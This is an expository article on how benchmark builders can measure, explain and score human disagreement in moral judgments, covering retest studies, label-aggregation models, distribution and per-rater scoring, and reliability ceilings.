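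After one round of votes, the two panels look identical. The builder of either can estimate the item variance at 0.10, the rater variance at 0.02 and the remainder at 0.13, but can't divide the remainder any further. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports the same limit in its data. With one observation for each combination of conditions, the most complex interaction can't be separated from error.

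The division matters because the same remedy would have very different effects on the two panels. If better instructions and more rest eliminated all momentary error, agreement between people would rise from 0.40 to 0.77 in Panel B (0.10/0.13) but only to 0.50 in Panel A (0.10/0.20). Panel A would gain less because most of its disagreement comes from raters' settled views, which training would not change.

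Researchers can also use the variances to plan a panel, in what the theory calls a decision study. The reliability of a panel's average answer is

item variance / (item variance + all other variance / number of raters)

The reliability of the average rating is 0.67 with three raters and 0.87 with ten. Both panels get the same figures, so a reliable average doesn't show that people agree. In Panel A, the average is a fairly precise estimate of the average view in a group whose members disagree.

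Real data can be much worse than either panel. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Of the variance from random factors, 29.1 percent came from general differences between annotators, 22.9 percent from annotators' differing reactions to particular items, 32.6 percent from the residual and only 7.3 percent from the items. Estimates from three people are rough, but removing one annotator sometimes changed which model came first. The study could separate the annotator-by-item part from the residual because each annotator rated several models' emojis for the same sentence. A moral benchmark, in which each rater judges each act once, has no such repetition.

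### Asking the same people again

Two studies of moral judgment have collected repeated answers, and both look much more like Panel A than Panel B.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, six cases appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, mixed in with dozens of others. The researchers shuffled the order of the details and swapped the patients' left and right positions to make the repeated cases harder to recognize. One case compared a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years with a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterward. The answers split 53 to 47 percent.

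Although the answers split about evenly overall, each person gave their own more frequent answer 86 percent of the time on average. This measure somewhat overstates consistency, because it can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59 percent. A fairer measure is how often two answers match. The published mean and spread imply that two answers by the same person matched roughly 80 percent of the time, and two answers by different people about 50 percent. On that estimate, about three fifths of the variation in answers to this case came from lasting differences between people.

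In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale twice, six to eight days apart, with the characters' names changed the second time. The correlation between first and second ratings, calculated separately for each dilemma, averaged 0.66. The comparable figure for the panels therefore leaves out differences between items, and is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 for Panel A and 0.20 for Panel B.

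A large part of the disagreement on these cases is therefore stable, but both studies also found plenty of instability. In the second study, nearly half of the ratings had shifted a week later, and 14 percent had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, which would change how a researcher classified those people from a single dilemma. The kidney experiment recruited 82 people and analyzed the 52 who stayed for at least half of the questions. Even in that group, only 5 people were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

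"Momentary error" may be a misleading name for this. Carelessness would most likely show up in fast answers, but in the kidney experiment people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (in the case above, 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice). Their answers were also less stable when the two patients came out nearly equal by the weights each person seemed to give to years of life gained, elderly dependents and the other details. Boerstler and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people waver on close calls. A benchmark builder has less reason to remove this wavering than to remove careless mistakes, because if a rater finds both verdicts almost equally good, an answer that changes from week to week fairly reflects that rater's view.

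Most of the changes were not well-considered changes of mind either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong thought that a change based on reasons should last, so they brought 241 people back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only about 17 percent of the changes between the first two rounds came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about the dilemmas.

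Outside ethics, the balance between lasting and passing differences among raters varies a lot with the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of unfamiliar faces for gender correlated at 0.87 with the same person's earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so people's judgments of which faces look dominant are fairly consistent over time but partly individual. A benchmark builder should run a retest on the benchmark's own items rather than assume that results from dilemmas about kidneys and trolleys apply to a question about a brother's taxes.

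Such a retest need not cover the whole benchmark, because statistical models can estimate the rater-by-item part when people rate only some items more than once. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* did this with pictures, and its model includes a term for repeated exposure, in case seeing something again changes how people rate it. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which would make disagreement seem more stable than it is. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimated that memory had little effect on repeated ratings of beauty. But a vivid dilemma may be easier to remember than a stock photograph, so it makes sense to wait a few weeks before the retest and change names and incidental details.

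### Tracing a split to its source

A retest shows how much disagreement lasts, but lasting disagreement may still come from a misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "acceptable" to mean "legal" will answer consistently. For the same reason, disagreement that persists in larger panels isn't necessarily real. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as more ratings are collected. This rules out an unlucky choice of a few raters as the cause, but raters in a large panel can still disagree because they interpret an ambiguous word differently.

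Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, sorts the sources of disagreement by whether they can be resolved. Overlapping categories, poor material, badly designed tasks and differences in competence each have a remedy. Disagreement that follows social identity, such as party, race or gender, is irreducible, and researchers should model it. She adds that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that one item can contain both.

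In moral cases, though, raters' identities are a poor guide to whether a disagreement can be resolved. Two sisters of the same party and faith can differ sincerely over whether to report their brother. A difference between groups can also be resolvable, for instance if people in one country read "acceptable" as "legal". *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the broader term "human label variation" for differences that arise from genuine disagreement, from subjectivity or because more than one view is plausible. A benchmark builder has to rule out other explanations before putting a particular split in this category.

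Rewriting the item is the most direct way to test why raters disagree. Suppose the builder suspects that raters split on item 3 because they imagined different sums. One group of new raters could read that the brother hid a few hundred dollars, and another that he hid several hundred thousand. If the first group mostly objects to the report and the second mostly approves, the missing sum may well have caused much of the original split. If both groups still divide about six to four, it probably didn't. Panels of ten are far too small for this experiment. To reliably detect a change from 60 to 80 percent "acceptable", the builder would need about 80 raters for each version. An easier check is to ask the original raters what sum they had assumed and see whether their answers predict their verdicts.

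Each rewritten version is a new case. If a benchmark builder adds details until everyone agrees, that doesn't show that confusion caused the original disagreement. The new case may just be easier to agree about, for example because the man now hides a fortune from the tax office and gambles it away.

Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons, and shouldn't try to guess them. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to judge whether one sentence followed from another and to explain their answers. The researchers then used those explanations to classify the causes of disagreement. Their classification agreed poorly with one that linguists had made earlier from the sentences alone (alpha of 0.30). In about 13 percent of items, people gave the same label but understood the text differently.

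An earlier study of the same task, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), let people choose several labels, but in 83 percent of responses they chose only one. This suggests that most of the variation was between people who were each fairly sure, though someone who picks one answer may still be close to picking another, as the kidney experiment showed.

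The most informative design asks annotators to explain their labels and then review them later. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's labels and explanations made sense, without knowing who had written which. On 37.6 percent of the items, annotators rejected something they had written themselves. The researchers had chosen items known to divide people, so the share would be lower in an ordinary dataset. Even so, a lot of the apparent disagreement was error by the annotators' own standards, though much disagreement remained after they had removed those errors.

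A moral benchmark could copy this. If a dissenter on item 3 wrote "she had no proof" and later rejects that reason because the case says the brother was hiding income, the vote probably came from a misreading. If the dissenter stands by "you don't hand your brother to the state over money", the vote was sincere. Other raters' verdicts on the reason are harder to interpret, because someone who ranks tax law above family may reject it only because they disagree. But if raters from the majority accept it as a sensible reason for a conclusion they don't share, that is direct evidence that the dissent is reasonable.

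Chew and colleagues used these second-round judgments to ask whether the annotators were aiming at one shared truth or at several individual ones. They argue that shared truth is the better description when variance between items dominates, and that individual truths are better when some pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's work while other pairs don't. They conclude that individual truths describe their data better, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The variance for pairs was 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The largest component, 1.16, was how strictly each annotator judged the others' work, which may reflect habit rather than a view about language. All of these estimates except the one for items rest on four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that patterned disagreement doesn't prove there are several truths, since people may agree because they share a shortcut,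 a training course or a level of expertise.

The persistence test that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used can help to distinguish raters who corrected a misreading during a discussion from those who merely conformed. If a dissenter switches to "acceptable" during the discussion and gives the same answer in private a month later, they probably found a reason convincing or corrected a misreading. If they have gone back to "unacceptable", the discussion produced little more than temporary agreement.

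### Models that assume one right answer

Many builders skip this detective work and use a statistical model to extract a single label from conflicting votes. The best known is by Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 with anesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. It assumes that each item has one true answer and that each rater reports it with certain error rates. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, the calculation alternates between two steps. Given some estimate of every rater's error rates, it works out how probable each answer is for each item:

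probability that answer k is true ∝ how common k is × the product, over all raters, of the chance that each would have given their answer if k were true

It then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

In the four dilemmas, sincere dissent lowers a rater's estimated accuracy. Suppose again that six raters sided with the majority every time. Of the four who dissented on item 3, one also dissented on items 2 and 4, another also dissented on item 2, and two dissented on nothing else. A simplified version of the calculation gives each rater a single accuracy figure, based on how often they matched the majority label. It adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer for each rater, so that nobody counts as infallible. The six then have an estimated accuracy of 5/6, and the four dissenters, in the order above,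 have 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 4/6.

On item 3, each of the six votes for "acceptable" multiplies the odds in its favor by five, giving 15,625 to 1. The two dissenters with an accuracy of 4/6 each halve the odds, and the one with 3/6 doesn't affect them. The last dissenter, who disagreed with the majority most often and whom the model estimates to be right only a third of the time, doubles the odds on "acceptable" by voting against it. The final odds are about 7,800 to 1, so the model treats a six-to-four vote as nearly certain.

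This is sensible when a question has one right answer. *DialToM* uses the model for questions about conversations, including what happened next in a conversation, which has a known outcome. For item 3, the only evidence that the dissenters are inaccurate is that they dissent. Sirotkina recommends such models for factual coding but warns that on evaluative tasks they favor whichever group is most numerous among the raters. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item, so missing a hard item counts less against a rater. It would penalize the four dissenters less, but it would still treat item 3 as a hard question that they got wrong.

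Cultural consensus theory looks more promising, because it was made for questions without a known answer. Anthropologists introduced it in the 1980s to find out what a community believes. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply it to the World Values Survey. They measure how closely each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions, then extract the main pattern of agreement. Each respondent gets a "competence" score for how well they fit that pattern, and the consensus answer is an average weighted by competence. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that high competence means closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge.

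Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, the theory includes a check for whether a consensus exists. Researchers calculate the ratio of the table's first eigenvalue to its second, which compares the strength of the main pattern with that of the next. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the check to simulated people judging moral scenarios and takes a ratio above 3 as evidence of one shared culture.

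The check can miss a stable minority. Suppose ten raters form two camps, one of six and one of four, and everyone within a camp gives the same answers. The camps agree with each other on 80 percent of the items and disagree on the rest. After correction for guessing, agreement is 1 within each camp and 0.6 between them, and the ratio is 4.3. The ten would pass the check as a single culture, the consensus key would match the six raters' answers on every contested item, and the other four would get competence scores about 12 percent lower. If the camps disagreed on 40 percent of the items, the ratio would drop to 1.8 and the check would detect the split. A builder who fills a benchmark with easy cases is therefore likely to find a consensus, so it is better to run the check separately on the contested items.

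Some versions of the theory, including the one that *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on, allow more than one consensus. These fit the two camps better because each camp can have its own answer key. They need many items on which the camps differ, since consensus models can't work from a single question, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes. Someone also has to read the contested items and the raters' reasons to find out whether a camp's members share a moral view or have misread the same word.

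## Scoring a model against raters who disagree

A retest and raters' reasons can establish that the four people who objected on item 3 were sincere, but their votes won't affect a model's score if the builder scores against the majority label. Perspectivism is the practice of keeping each rater's judgment in the data and using it to train or score models. Builders who adopt it must choose among several scoring methods, which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

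### Where the idea came from

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked online workers how two terms in a sentence from a medical text were related, for example whether a drug treats a disease or prevents it. Workers agreed completely about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that only hints that antibiotics treat typhus, by describing the wartime use of DDT against the insects that carry it while antibiotics were scarce. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information about the sentence. They recorded the votes on each sentence as a row of counts, one for each possible answer, which is effectively a rating distribution.

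They also claimed that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. A benchmark builder can score models against people's votes without accepting that claim.

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) called the alternative to majority labels "data perspectivism", and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) developed it in a later paper with the same title. One of their objections is that a majority label can represent almost nobody. In one emotion-recognition study they cite, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In another study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images.

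Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism from strong. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments for each item and then reduce them to one label, usually by a vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments when they train or score a model. By this definition, the majority key for the four dilemmas is already weakly perspectivist. Sirotkina defines the difference by what each group believes. Weak perspectivists believe that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it, while strong perspectivists allow several valid answers. The *Perspectivist Data Manifesto* recommends publishing every rating, but a builder can do that and still score models against the majority. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and argue that researchers still usually treat disagreement as technical noise.

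### Scoring against the distribution

The simplest strong method compares shares. For each item, the builder calculates the share of raters who answered "acceptable", then gets a matching share from the model, usually by asking it the same question many times and counting its answers. The score is the average gap between the two:

mean absolute error = (1 / number of items) × Σ |raters' share − model's share|

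Suppose Model A gives the majority answer every time, as Model M did earlier, and Model B varies its answers.

| Item | Raters' share "acceptable" | Model A | Model B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broken lunch date) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (sweater) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 (tax report) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 (wallet) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
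| **Average** | | | | **0.175** | **0.0375** |

Model A matches all four majority labels and has 100 percent accuracy. Model B gives "acceptable" less than half the time on item 3, so it misses that label and scores 75 percent. But Model B does better on mean absolute error, where Model A's error is almost five times as large.

Each ranking is correct for a different construct. Accuracy suits a claim about predicting the majority view, and Model A correctly predicts what most of the panel would say about the tax report, while Model B does not. Mean absolute error suits a claim about matching the distribution of ratings. Model B's answers show that the report would divide people, whereas Model A's suggest that nobody would object. If benchmark builders haven't settled on a construct, their choice of metric can determine which model ranks higher.

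Accuracy can also change sharply when a model's share crosses 0.5. If Model B's share on item 3 rose from 0.45 to 0.51, its accuracy would rise from 75 to 100 percent, while its mean absolute error would fall only from 0.0375 to 0.0225. The error measure also doesn't reward a model for hedging on every item. A model that answered "acceptable" half the time on each item would have an error of 0.325, worse than either A or B.

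Many researchers use a divergence instead, a measure from information theory of how badly one distribution approximates another. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ over answers of (raters' share × ln(raters' share / model's share))

For Model B on item 3, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.55) = 0.045. For Model A it is infinite on items 2, 3 and 4, because on each of them Model A never gives at least one of the answers that raters chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. Measured in bits, it averages 0.099 for Model A and 0.004 for Model B, so by this measure Model A is about 24 times worse.

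Divergences can also give different penalties to errors of the same size. On item 3, predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 are both 20 points off, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.105 for the first and only 0.081 for the second, even though the second gets the majority wrong. Cross-entropy, a related measure, penalizes even a perfect prediction of a split item. *Beyond Consensus* cites work by Rizzi and colleagues that found such problems in cross-entropy and, to a lesser extent, in divergences. For a yes-or-no moral question, the plain difference in shares is easier to interpret.

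### Scoring against each rater

A model can match the distribution without knowing who holds which view. The other strong method asks it to predict each rater's own answer. The measure for yes-or-no answers is the share of raters the model gets wrong, averaged over items:

error rate for an item = (1 / number of raters) × Σ |rater's answer − predicted answer|

"Acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, so every wrong prediction adds one to the sum.

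Suppose a model predicts that four raters will object on item 3, but the four it names are among the six who approved. Its predicted distribution is perfect, yet it is wrong about eight of the ten raters. With yes-or-no answers, the error in the overall share is never larger than the per-rater error, because each mistake about a rater changes the total by only one and opposite mistakes cancel out.

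When a model can't distinguish individual raters, the per-rater measure also rewards it for ignoring the minority. Such a model might correctly predict that item 3 will split six to four, but not which raters will be in the minority. If it assigns six "acceptable" and four "unacceptable" predictions at random, it will be wrong about 48 percent of raters on average. If it predicts "acceptable" for everyone, it will be wrong about only 40 percent. A builder who adopted this measure out of respect for dissenters could therefore end up rewarding the behavior of Model A.

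### The LeWiDi 2025 results

LeWiDi ("Learning with Disagreements") is a series of public competitions in which teams build systems to predict conflicting labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, which scored systems both ways. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. None of the four datasets concerns right and wrong, but a moral benchmark could use the same methods.

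| Dataset | Raters' task | Items | Raters | Distribution error: best team / baseline | Per-rater error: best team / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Rate a reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| MultiPICo | Say whether a reply is ironic (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Paraphrase Detection | Rate how far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
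| VariErr NLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

The baseline gives every item the most common answer or distribution from the training data. Distribution errors are not comparable between rows. For irony and inference, the organizers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for all possible answers. On a yes-or-no question this is twice the difference in shares, so the best irony system was off by about 21 percentage points. For the two rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. Predicting a 5 when the real vote was a 6 therefore adds less error than predicting a 1. The per-rater errors on those scales are the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings,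 divided by the length of the scale.

Systems struggled to predict individual raters' answers when there were many raters. On irony, the best system got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, against 31.6 percent for a baseline that uses no information about the raters, and no other team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Systems did far better on the two datasets with only four raters, but the three leading teams also used those raters' written explanations, which can nearly reveal the label. The low error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well systems would do on a benchmark that collects only votes.

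The top three teams predicted individuals first and then added up their predictions to get the distribution. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, showed a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as it could before asking for the next one. Those examples accounted for much of its success, while adding the raters' demographic details made almost no difference. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. For a moral benchmark, this suggests having each rater judge many cases and publishing an anonymous identifier with every vote, since a rater's past objections are probably more useful than their age.

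Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show how well systems predict known raters' answers on new items, but not how well they would predict new raters. The competition also took its labels from the first round of VariErr NLI, before the annotators reviewed their work and rejected some of their own answers. A system could lose credit for failing to predict a mistake that the annotator later withdrew.

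### Forum dilemmas and the even split

Russo and colleagues applied distribution scoring to moral judgment. They began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, in which people on a Reddit forum ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini retold each post without the forum's jargon. To reduce the chance that models would recall the original threads, the researchers kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never recognized as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. They then asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human judgments.

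Models came close to people on dilemmas where nearly all commenters agreed. On dilemmas that split commenters almost evenly, GPT models were off by about 0.34, and a "council" that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model did only slightly better, at about 0.3. Models often gave one verdict nearly every time on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender didn't improve on the plain GPT models.

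The averages over all dilemmas need a baseline. The researchers sorted the dilemmas by level of agreement into five bands of almost equal size, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent. If dilemmas are spread evenly within the bands, a program that always answered "half and half" would have an average error of about 0.25, as would one that always gave the majority verdict with total certainty. The GPT models averaged 0.23 to 0.25, the council 0.22 and the Claude models 0.29 to 0.33. The best models of early 2025 therefore did about as well overall as the "half and half" program. They did much better than it on the clear cases but much worse on the contested ones, where its error would be only about 0.05.

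Russo and colleagues also found a way to reduce the error. They extracted the moral values that people and models mentioned in their explanations. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2 percent of theirs. Before each question, the researchers then gave the model a few values drawn at random from those commenters tended to raise on that topic. The average error fell from 0.22 to 0.08 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most contested dilemmas. The error of 0.05 is no better than that of answering "half and half", and we would expect varied instructions to produce varied answers. The overall error of 0.08 is more impressive, because a model can reach it only by distinguishing clear cases from contested ones. But the values came from the same commenters whose verdicts the model had to match, so the method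 still needs to be tested on other people.

Forum commenters are convenient raters, but they have serious limits as a panel. They chose to join the forum and chose which posts to answer, and Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they are more expressive and more comfortable sharing personal matters online than most people. They can usually read earlier comments before adding their own, so their verdicts aren't independent. Commenters judge whether someone behaved like an "asshole", which the researchers translated into "unacceptable", although a person can be within their rights and still behave like one. The researchers also dropped the verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. If a retelling left out the detail that divided the forum, a model would lose credit for giving the same verdict each time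 on an easier case.

### Indecision and repeated answers

When raters must choose one of two options, a six-to-four split can come from ten people with firm opinions or from ten who could hardly decide, and their choices don't show which. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference by asking language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They used cases that earlier researchers had put to people.

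In one experiment, each model chose which of two patients should get a kidney, judging each of 14 pairs 60 times. Among people, 17.3 percent of answers went to the less popular patient in a pair. Models departed from their own usual choice in between 0.24 percent (two of 840) and 6.19 percent of answers. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people used it across most of the cases and models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little for most models.

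On the controversial pairs from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, most models repeatedly favored the patient most people had not chosen. Such a model would score badly under either method, because it matches neither the split among raters nor the majority's choice.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on choices by 132 people, some of whose answers were coin flips. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45 percent of held-out answers to 66 percent, and all four models began to flip coins. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the coin flips people chose. A builder who compared only how often models and people flipped coins could miss this failure. Even a person's coin flip may not mean that they found the reasons balanced. Hosseini, who led the study, told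 Fetzer (2026), in a Penn State news story, that people may flip the coin because they don't want to accept agency over the outcome.

Critics say it is unfair to compare many answers from one model with single answers from many people. A thoughtful person asked 60 times about the same two patients would probably give the same answer nearly every time, and nobody would accuse that person of ignoring pluralism. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they don't treat the model as a population. They are interested in what happens when very many people consult one system. If it always favors the same patient, all those people get the same advice, however divided the public is.

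That answer supports a claim about a system's effect on its users, but not a claim about how well a model can estimate public opinion. Model A might answer "acceptable" every time and still reply "about 60 percent" when asked what share of people would agree. A builder should therefore report how much a model's answers vary across repeated samples separately from how well it estimates opinion when asked.

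Sampling also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Russo and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 reduced the error of GPT-4o-mini from 0.34 to 0.25 and that of Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 0.41 to 0.29. The models were unchanged, so the lower error is hardly evidence that they understood moral disagreement better. A distribution score from repeated sampling therefore means little unless the builder fixes and reports the temperature.

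### Soft labels that still assume one answer

Some researchers account for disagreement while still assuming that each item has a single correct label. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compares language models with nearly 700 annotators who had marked the moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) expressed in more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Skorski and Landowska used a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model, which starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong and updates it from the data. They treated each language model as another annotator and estimated its error rates.

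The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, the average of a rater's accuracy when a value is present and when it is absent. They missed 19.4 percent of the moral content inferred in the analysis, compared with 52.7 percent for the average human, but had a higher false-alarm rate (16.1 percent against 10.1 percent).

Dawid and Skene's method gives each label a probability that measures how sure the analyst should be that it is the one true label, not the share of raters who chose it. Earlier, a simplified version of the calculation turned the six-to-four vote on item 3 into near certainty. With ten thousand equally reliable raters and the same split, the probability would be even closer to 1, but the share who found the report acceptable would still be 60 percent. A builder who wants to match opinion and uses these probabilities as the target will therefore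 teach or reward too much confidence. In Cabitza and colleagues' terms, the method is weakly perspectivist.

Assuming a hidden truth also affects how the result is interpreted. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people often overlook moral content that models detect. They asked an independent expert to check posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert sided with the model on most of them. One post asks whether Emmanuel Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for earlier uprisings. No annotator marked it as moral, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked it for care, fairness and authority. That may be a subtle reading or an overgenerous one. If people reasonably differ over how strongly a text must hint at a value to count as expressing it, some of these "misses" reflect a stricter standard. The expert saw only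 posts where the model had found more, so the check couldn't show how often the stricter reading was right.

### Errors and prejudices in the target

Strong perspectivists keep every label, including careless ones. *Beyond Consensus* cites research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. A model scored against such data loses credit when it doesn't reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Basile and colleagues concede the problem and include how to separate subjectivity from error among their open research questions.

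Aroyo and Welty had a partial solution. They measured how far each worker's answers departed from everyone else's, after setting aside the least clear sentences so that workers weren't penalized for being given them. They classed workers as low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally didn't agree with any other worker either. This protects a minority whose members think alike, but not a lone dissenter. In the four dilemmas, the rater who objected to the white lie and to the tax report but approved of keeping the cash would be the most likely to be classed as low quality, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether that person was clicking at random or has unusual views. The retest and the request for reasons described earlier would help distinguish the two.

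Prejudice is harder to deal with because prejudiced raters are often consistent and agree with one another, so retesting won't remove their votes. If four raters out of ten condemn a couple for marrying across racial lines, a model earns a perfect distribution score only by condemning the couple 40 percent of the time. The distribution describes opinions without justifying them. That matters little when the claim is that the model predicts people's opinions, but a great deal when a company trains its model to imitate the distribution.

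Perspectivists can fairly answer that majority voting doesn't remove prejudice either. If six of the ten raters had condemned the couple, the answer key would contain only that condemnation. Basile and colleagues say a main benefit of their approach is that it avoids presenting a dominant group's opinion as objective advice. They also cite work in which researchers grouped the raters of a hate speech dataset by how they had labeled it, revealing social differences that a single label would have hidden. When the votes are available, other people can at least find the pattern and argue about it.

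Benchmark builders still have to decide how to handle the disagreement, and measuring the distance between distributions doesn't settle that. *Beyond Consensus* notes that studies in this field often report gaps between groups without specifying what would count as fair. Builders make a moral judgment whether they keep or exclude the four votes against the couple. The honest course is to publish all the votes, state any exclusion and the reason for it, and report the score with and without the excluded votes.

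### Raters whom models predict badly

Per-rater scoring may benefit minorities least, even though it appeals to people who worry about them. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets, including some about everyday social norms. They calculated how often each rater's answers differed from other raters' answers to the same text. They then hid 5 percent of the ratings and checked whether the algorithms predicted them less accurately for raters who disagreed more with others.

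The researchers measured error as the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, scaled so that 1 is the largest possible. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the error, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. The result held when they left out any one family of algorithms. The number of ratings a person had supplied had no significant effect on error, which surprised the researchers, who had expected larger errors for people with few ratings.

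Some of this is nearly inevitable, because an algorithm that learns from other people's answers will do worse on someone who answers differently. The study also did not use chatbots to make predictions directly, so the result may not carry over to systems like Opt-ICL. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate predictions should concentrate on guidelines that increase agreement. For contested moral cases that would be bad advice, because it would improve the score by removing the differences the benchmark is supposed to capture, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment.

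An average error rate can hide large differences between raters. Model A, which predicts the majority answer for everyone, gets 7 of the 40 votes on the four dilemmas wrong, so its average per-rater error rate is 0.175. Under the pattern of dissent assumed in the last section, it makes no errors for six of the raters, one error in four for each of two others, two for another, and three for the person who would keep the cash.

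Perspectivists reply that a majority key serves that last rater just as badly and hides the failure. They are right, but scoring against individual raters reveals the failure only if builders look for it. Builders should report the error for each rater, or at least for the quarter of raters whom the model predicts worst, alongside the average. This would distinguish two models with the same error rate of 0.175 if one spread its mistakes evenly over the panel and the other made them all when predicting the raters who disagree with everyone else.

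## How far rater reliability limits a score

A model could predict exactly how a population judges every case and still lose points, because the raters who supplied the answers are only a sample of that population. The reliability ceiling, or noise ceiling, is the best score any model could be expected to reach against a given set of human ratings. Without it, a builder can't tell whether a correlation of 0.80 is mediocre or close to the best possible. Many builders use the wrong ceiling because they assume a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other.

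### The square root of reliability

Classical test theory, psychologists' standard account of measurement error, treats each rating as the sum of two parts:

rating = true score + error

The "true score" is the average rating an item would get from the whole population of raters. For a yes-or-no question about whether something is acceptable, it is the share of the population who would say yes. It need not match the morally correct answer. The "error" is any difference between one rater's answer and the true score, so it includes sincere disagreement as well as mistakes.

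The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. When several raters judge an item, their errors partly cancel, and the panel's average comes closer to the true score. The reliability of these averages is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. Now suppose a perfect model gives the true score for every item. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between the model's answers and the panel averages is simply the variance of the true scores. The correlation is therefore

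variance of true scores / √(variance of true scores × variance of panel averages) = √reliability

A model that knows only the items can't be expected to do better, though it might by luck on a small benchmark. Psychologists call it attenuation when measurement error weakens a correlation in this way.

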